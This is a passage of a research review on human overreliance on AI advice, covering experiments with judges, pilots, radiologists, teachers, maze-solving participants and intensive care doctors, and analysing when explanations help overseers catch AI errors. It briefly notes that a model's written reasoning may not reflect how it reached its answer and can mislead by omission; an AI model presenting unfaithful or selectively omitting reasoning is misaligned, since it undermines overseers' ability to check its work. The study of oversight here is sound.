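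However, the Kentucky figures don't measure the effect of wording alone. The recommendation came from the legislature, which judges have more reason to heed than an unfamiliar piece of software. Albright also studied whether judges followed the recommendation, not whether their decisions improved. Blame also probably doesn't explain the hotline results, because nobody would have blamed the participants for anything.

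Descriptions can steer people too. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots chose where to divert a simulated flight after their destination closed. The AI system favoured Hanover but did not account for the heavy traffic that made it a poor choice. Of the eight pilots in each group, one chose Hanover without AI, six chose it when the system recommended airports, and four chose it when the system only highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red. In a fourth group, which had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency, three pilots chose it.

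With groups this small, the difference between six and four could easily be due to chance. The pilots' comments are more informative. The system had marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. One gave this as the reason for looking at Hanover. The system made no recommendation to that pilot, but marking Berlin's runways in red still favoured Hanover. The hotline flag was also selective, since it reported only the risk of violence. Showing the evidence without a verdict, which researchers have tried in fact-checking, still requires someone to choose the evidence.

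### Telling people that the advice came from an AI

Framing also includes the stated source of advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Human experts prepared all the advice and made it wrong in two of the eight cases. The study attributed the advice to "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, in half the design and to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist, in the other half. It described both as having a record on a par with experts in the field.

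Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy under either label. Among radiologists, 28% accepted the wrong diagnosis both times and 28% rejected it both times. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted it both times and 17% rejected it both times. Like the pilots in the engine-fire test, radiologists expressed more doubt than they acted on. They rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group.

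These figures are a generous measure of how often doctors caught errors, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, whatever the doctor proposed instead. The study also had no group without advice, so some of the doctors might have made the same mistakes unaided.

A label did matter in an experiment on 1,339 Greek teachers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each teacher a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw an exercise with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Each teacher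 then gave their own mark.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as the algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% (p = 0.003). Teachers were therefore less likely to correct an unfairly low mark when they believed an AI had given it. For lenient suggestions, the label made no significant difference (1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm), but that estimate is imprecise enough that its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A pooled analysis did, however, find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient situations.

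Teachers left much of the error in place under both labels, and removing the word "algorithm" would have corrected little of it. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been 3 points from the fair mark. Teachers' marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average, about half of the original error or more, even though the checklist nearly gave them the answer.

It is also unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect for harsh marks to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. Yet teachers rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both situations. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so their choices may have partly shaped the ratings.

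Other experts have relied on advice less when they thought it came from an AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection, and then a test result that appeared either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test, which doctors commonly use. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. Those who used it overlooked that its positive and negative results were not equally informative, and the doctors prescribed more antibiotics with the AI than with the dipstick.

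These experiments may disagree partly because they compared the AI with different sources. Gaube and colleagues compared it with a radiologist whose record was just as good, while the Danish doctors compared it with a test they already knew well. Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not reliably make them check it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, likewise found that labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive in a survey of 1,601 Americans.

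## Maze puzzles and the cost of checking an explanation

Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably make people check it either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions), whereas many earlier experiments used an AI far more accurate than the participants, which rewards blind agreement.

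After screening, each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% with the AI's highlights as well. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved scores over the answer and confidence alone.

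These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was about 5% higher with explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot those mistakes on their own. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, so the results may depend heavily on which items were chosen.

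Some groups also saw the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of those who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, only 17 (5%) mentioned doing so.

### Overreliance as a choice

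In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the time and effort needed to check the AI's answer against the benefit of a correct answer. On this view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they hardly made checking easier. Judging a beer review is easy without help, and following an argument about an LSAT question may take as much thought as answering the question.

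Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words, but a few symbols make the predictions clearer. Let *q* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and *B* the value to her of correcting a wrong answer. Let *T* be the effort of doing the task herself and *C* the effort of checking the AI's explanation, both in the same units as *B*. If either method would reveal any error and let her correct it, she should look into the answer when

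*q* × *B* > the smaller of *T* and *C*

and otherwise accept it unchecked. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only when *C* < *q* × *B* < *T*, meaning that checking is worth the effort with the explanation but not without it.

If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a correct answer is worth 50 cents to an overseer, checking an answer is worth 10 cents to her on average. If solving a large maze feels like 15 cents' worth of effort and tracing a highlighted path feels like 3, she will check the AI's answer only when the path is highlighted. If a small maze takes 2 cents' worth of effort to solve, she would find the error without the path. If a correct answer is worth only one cent, checking is worth 0.2 cents, so she accepts the AI's answer in every case.

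The same arithmetic implies that people should check less as AI improves. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases instead of once in five, checking each answer is worth a twentieth as much. The maze experiments did not test this, because they kept the AI's accuracy at about 80%.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

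The first experiment used easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) and hard (50 × 50) mazes. The second replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which are much harder to follow. The fourth paid each participant one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table gives the estimated differences in overreliance. The estimates appear to be in log odds, so the last column converts them to odds ratios. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the statistical model.

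| Comparison (more overreliance expected in the first) | Maze | Estimate (95% credible interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze vs easy maze, no explanation | – | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
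| Written directions vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| One-cent vs 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes, and the fourth experiment found the same effect. Higher pay also reduced overreliance. Written directions did no better than showing the answer alone. These results all fit the theory.

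The evidence on easier mazes is less convincing. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the path would help in medium mazes, but the result was inconclusive. They also predicted no effect in easy mazes and counted this as confirmed, although the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. The experiments therefore show that a path helps in hard mazes, but they don't show that it helps more there than in easy ones.

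In the third experiment, which was exploratory, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer in this condition, but it had only 15 participants. The blue marking also required the experimenters to know where the AI had gone wrong. A program can easily detect when a path crosses a wall, but few real tasks have such a simple test for errors.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for one that also had an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People evidently value explanations that save them work, but they might value them even if they never used them to catch errors.

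Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two similar experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not seem large, and later concluded that even the long passages were too easy to skim. That may well be right, but the theory is hard to refute. Nobody measures *T* and *C* in advance, so researchers can explain almost any null result by saying the task was too easy or the explanation too hard.

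The theory also doesn't explain why explanations made people accept more wrong answers in the study by Bansal and colleagues. A useless explanation shouldn't change the effort needed to check an answer, since people can ignore it. To increase overreliance, it would have to change something else, most likely *q*, because a good argument for a wrong answer may convince people that the AI is probably right. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of their experiments, and a list of left and right turns is not very persuasive.

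### Which explanations people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let them verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone who follows a highlighted path to an exit without hitting a wall knows that the answer is right. (The reverse doesn't hold, since a path that crosses a wall leaves open the possibility of another route to the same exit.)

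Most explanations in the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed were feature-based, meaning they showed which parts of the input most influenced the AI. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but someone who reads only them will probably agree with the AI. Highlighting can work well for other questions, such as where Einstein was born. If the AI answers Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance.

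A small change to the task can also make an explanation of little use for checking. Suppose the question is which of three exits is closest. A valid path to one exit does not show that the other two are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect the path to help little unless the AI also shows the shortest paths to the others. Much real advice requires a similar comparison. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know whether it is better than the alternatives.

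Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people given explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. People with explanations did better than both in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so they could easily have judged an explanation checkable because it had succeeded.

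### Hard judgments and misleading examples

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite of the maze result. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, with advice from an AI. About half also saw feature-based highlights. The researchers analyzed 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and measured each one's difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI. About 92% chose the same profession for the easiest biography, compared with about 47% for the hardest.

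Highlights reduced agreement with the AI's mistakes on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039 for the interaction). The published estimates imply that it disappeared once about 60% of people working alone would choose the same answer. This evidence is suggestive at best. There were only fourteen biographies, and when the researchers split them into easy, medium and hard groups and compared each with unaided decisions, the two displays did not differ significantly.

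The conflict probably arises because the tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but a valid path is equally easy to recognise in both. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions, and highlighting the words "patients" and "research" doesn't show whether the person is a physician or a professor. Medical diagnosis is often difficult in the same way as the hard biographies.

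Example-based explanations, which show similar cases from the AI's training data, have produced conflicting results. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right seven times. They used Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, averaged over participants:

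| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature-based | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Example-based | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw examples were more likely than those who saw only features to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. But they were also more likely than people who saw no explanation to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points). Two photographs of similar-looking birds are easy to compare with the original, so checking the AI's answer seemed to take little effort. But the resemblance may be what misled the AI, in which case the comparison makes its mistake look reasonable.

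In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), by contrast, examples supported appropriate reliance better than features did, probably because participants could see how the AI had done on each example. If it had been wrong on both, they had good reason to doubt it on the new case. Casolin and colleagues showed their examples without labels, so their participants got no such warning.

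### Overseers who cannot check at any price

Everyone in the maze experiments knew what a valid path looked like. Fok and Weld point out that checking always depends on some knowledge of this kind. Someone checking an AI's reading of a prostate scan has to know where the prostate is and what a tumour looks like. To allow for differences in skill, let *s* be the chance that the overseer would recognise an error if she checked the explanation. Checking is then worthwhile when

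*q* × *s* × *B* > *C*

If she has no relevant skill, *s* is zero, and no value of *B* makes checking worthwhile. The theory therefore predicts that bonuses, warnings about the stakes and clearer layouts will not help her catch errors. An explanation can still influence her by making the AI seem more or less competent.

Accepting every answer from the AI may be the best policy for a person who can only guess among four exits. She would be right 25% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time by following an AI with 80% accuracy. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. That is a fair way to judge her decision, but an organisation would be mistaken to count her approval as a safeguard, because she approves the AI's wrong answers too.

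One remedy for an overseer's lack of expertise is to give her something she can check. A layperson who can't assess a medical claim may notice that the cited source doesn't support it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on a language model's incorrect answers, though broken or worthless links presumably would not. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets this experiment as evidence that features that make an answer easier to check work differently from features that make it look authoritative.

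Simplifying a model's reasoning is not enough to help people judge its answers, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 19 students judged whether a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. In larger tests, which used AI models in place of human readers, simplifying the reasoning made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones on a set of school arithmetic problems. Two methods that added new information did better. The first, used for mathematics, compared the answer with the model's other attempts and pointed out where they disagreed. The second, used for factual questions, had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. This second method helps only if the overseer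 has good reason to trust the stronger model.

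## Doctors shown heatmaps, diagnoses and written reasoning

Radiologists know what a tumour looks like, so they should be better able to check an AI's reading of a scan than people who don't. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image is, which helps decide whether a woman needs a biopsy. They also saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

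| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists performed about equally well regardless of experience when the AI's suggestion was right, but the more experienced ones did much better when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram looked, which in practice could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

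These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these readings with unaided ones, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. An error rate of 30% is much higher than a hospital would want, but which way this biases the results is unclear. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so each error might be more likely to mislead them when the system rarely fails.

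*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' assessments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. They may have easily recognised the marked spots as harmless variations in the blood vessels.

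When an AI misses a cancer, it marks no spot for the reader to examine. In a mammography experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

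### What a heatmap shows

Many systems for reading scans explain their answers with heatmaps. A common method is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. The AI is a network that passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image it responded. To explain a score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM works as follows:

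1. It calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if a filter's response changed slightly at each point of the grid.
2. It averages these values to give the filter a single weight.
3. It multiplies each filter's grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets any negative totals to zero.
4. It enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top in colour.

If *A*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the response of filter *k* at a point and *w*ₖ is the filter's weight, then

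heat at (*x*, *y*) = the larger of 0 and Σₖ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

A heatmap shows which areas of the X-ray supported the network's score, but not what the network detected there. Colour over the bottom of a lung could mean that the network responded to an infection, fluid from a failing heart or an old scar. If a network has learned to overdiagnose heart failure in obese patients, its heatmap may still highlight the heart, where a doctor would also look, and the colours would not show that the patient's weight had raised the score. Heatmaps can expose cruder mistakes, such as a network responding to a printed label in the corner of the X-ray.

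Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The predictions included heatmaps for 226 of the clinicians.

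Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, about a fifth of the loss, which could be due to chance. They therefore gave little protection against the biased model, though they didn't make clinicians noticeably more gullible, unlike the explanations in some of the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

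One reason may be the display's design. The trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, states that the model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 and that a heatmap appeared only if the score was above 50. If a model biased against heart failure gave that diagnosis a score of 30, clinicians saw no heatmap for it and so had no explanation to question.

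### When pointing to the right place is enough

Heatmaps have helped in a task that depends mostly on finding the right location. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's assessment (p = 0.010). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images a reader flags and the share of healthy images a reader clears. Both groups flagged 90.4% of the diseased images, so the improvement came entirely from clearing more healthy ones. The figures imply that radiologists cleared about 77% of healthy images with heatmaps and 68% without.

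A heatmap makes a false alarm easy to check, because a radiologist can look at the spot it colours and see that it is only a rib or a blood vessel. It is much less useful for deciding between pneumonia and heart failure, which can affect the same parts of the lungs.

Other evidence on heatmaps is less encouraging. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and the neurosurgeons saw the map only after considering each case twice.

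Cancer staging involves finding lesions and working out what stage they indicate together. Radiologists interviewed for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) could use one type of explanation to verify individual lesions, but not to check how the AI had combined them into a stage.

Heatmaps and boxes drawn on a scan are local explanations, because they concern a single case. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for example by showing a typical X-ray of the disease it has diagnosed. A doctor can compare this with the patient's X-ray, but a resemblance can be misleading, as it was for participants identifying birds in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues.

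### Explaining a recommended dose

Doctors also get advice on treatment, where there may be no agreed right answer to check against. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor read 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with the patient measurements that had influenced it most.

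Adding an explanation did not measurably change how much the AI's advice influenced doctors' doses. The advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one, and it shifted vasopressor doses by the same amount in both conditions. There was also no relationship between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the advice. Several said the measurements the AI relied on made little physiological sense, so at least some of them had compared the explanation with what they knew.

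In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined whether explanations help doctors reject dangerous advice, which the previous experiment didn't test. They used a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Nineteen doctors wore glasses that tracked their gaze. They chose doses, saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then revise the doses.

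The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Fixations on a typical explanation averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. That gap could be due to chance, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

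The doctors could reject some of the bad advice without studying the explanations, because an experienced doctor can often tell from the number alone that a dose is dangerous. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. Their final fluid doses, however, were about as close to the unsafe recommendations (155 ml an hour away) as to the safe ones (171 ml). The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the explanations they rated highly were not the ones they looked at most.

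### Written reasoning compared with a list of alternatives

Written reasoning did much better than these displays in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a menu.

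One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4 in different forms:

- **Bare diagnosis** (24 radiologists): one diagnosis, with no explanation or a very brief one.
- **List** (30 radiologists): the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. Doctors call this a differential diagnosis and routinely draw up such lists themselves.
- **Reasoning** (23 radiologists): a step-by-step argument of about 190 words leading to one diagnosis.

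Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown only a diagnosis (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points more accurate than the list group (p = 0.004). Neither of those groups was significantly more accurate than radiologists working without AI. Participants found the AI about equally helpful in all three forms, so asking doctors which display they prefer would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

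The advantage over working alone is well supported. It held for both general radiologists and specialists, and rose to 15.1 points after adjustment for experience, computer skills and similar factors. The advantages over the other displays are less certain, because they were no longer significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.081 for the bare diagnosis and 0.325 for the list).

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

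Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong diagnoses do not support their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors when reasoning is compared with a bare diagnosis. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for cases where the AI's explanation was correct and the second is for cases where it was not.

| | Bare diagnosis | List | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
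| Cases in which the AI's diagnosis (or first choice) was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 90.1%, 81.2% | 87.7%, 75.0% | 90.8%, 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25.0%, 30.6% | 63.3%, 80.0% | 30.4% (explanation always incorrect) |

Radiologists accepted about 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they did not. The reasoning looks effective against overreliance only when compared with the list. The AI was wrong in only four cases, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of one.

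The higher accuracy came mostly from cases the AI got right. Based on the table's percentages and the group sizes, radiologists in the reasoning group gave a correct answer that matched the AI's in about 74% of their assessments, compared with 66% or 67% in the bare-diagnosis group. This difference accounts for the entire 7.2-point advantage. More than half of it is because GPT-4 was more accurate when told to reason step by step, getting 16 cases right instead of 15. The rest is because radiologists accepted slightly more of its correct answers.

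Reasoning therefore reduced underreliance, which benefits patients. It still outperformed the bare diagnosis in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct (odds ratio about 1.7, p = 0.016). But reasoning had no significant advantage when Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the AI's output was equally correct in all three forms. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI.

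GPT-4 working alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so those who saw its reasoning would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The researchers used a version from early 2024. Models are now much better, and the errors they still make might be harder to spot.

### Why the list did worse

Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses accepted most of the AI's wrong first choices, even though such a list should remind doctors that the first answer may be wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. They cite research on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a problem. People shown an incomplete tree tend to overlook the missing causes, and a longer list may make this worse.

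This can explain only some of the errors. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in four of them, but it was in second place in the other three. In those three cases, the order of the list may have misled radiologists by presenting the wrong diagnosis as the most likely. A list with a justification for every entry may also make it seem that someone has already compared the alternatives, whereas radiologists who saw a single diagnosis had to think of the alternatives themselves.

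The comparison is also not entirely fair to lists. The first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in only four with reasoning, and the extra cases may have been ones in which the wrong answer was especially plausible. Nor do alternatives always strengthen the first answer. Bansal and colleagues found the reverse when they showed the case for a single rival answer in low-confidence cases, whereas the radiologists saw a ranked list every time. (Trials of displays that tell physicians how likely the AI is to be right come later.)

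### Reasoning a doctor can test

One of the easier cases was echinococcosis, a tapeworm infection that forms cysts in the liver. An AI's written reasoning might be that the cyst has a calcified wall and contains smaller cysts, and that both are typical of the infection. A radiologist can check the scan for both features and knows from training whether they are typical. If the wall isn't calcified, the argument for the diagnosis is weaker. A heatmap over the same cyst contains no such claims for the radiologist to check.

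Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This matters less when a doctor is checking a single diagnosis, because the doctor can check the stated findings directly, such as whether the cyst wall is calcified. It matters more if the doctor uses the reasoning to judge whether the model is reliable in general. Written reasoning can also mislead by omitting something, such as a test result that doesn't fit the diagnosis, and a doctor who checks only the stated findings will not notice the omission.

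However, having reasoning they could check did not make the radiologists better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. The reasoning was incorrect in all four cases where it led to a wrong diagnosis, so there was a mistake to find each time. The radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses about equally often whether or not the reasoning was sound. Flawed reasoning would probably have made them more hesitant if they had been checking it closely. Checking 190 words against a scan takes effort, and they were completing a 20-case online survey with no bonus for accuracy.

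### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors may also discover that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from this evidence. The first of two experiments presented 105 doctors with 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

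The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50 (70 minus 20). Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

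In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. Doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

Some of this overestimation may come from the rating scale. A doctor who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would answer 70, which is close to the ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients in both experiments. But that share was the same for both labels, so this interpretation can't explain why the doctors rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other patients.

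Doctors who followed the labels also saw less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. In the second, doctors had a better chance to learn from the patients labelled as having low sensitivity. On average, they treated about 11 of these 30 patients, and would typically have seen a similar share of the treated and untreated patients recover (about eight of 11 and 13 of 19). They still rated the drug as moderately effective for these patients.

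Vinas and colleagues recognise that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease and were not told whether the AI had been validated. In a real hospital, doctors would have the patient's history and test results, and might be more willing to doubt a system described as experimental. In the first experiment, however, the doctors' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was did not predict how strongly the labels influenced them.

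## Showing physicians how likely the AI is to be wrong

The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had no information about how reliable the AI was. An overseer who knew which cases the AI was most likely to get wrong could focus her effort on those. Two trials in Pakistan measured how much physicians' scores fall when a chatbot's advice contains errors, and tested whether an accuracy rating beside the advice helps.

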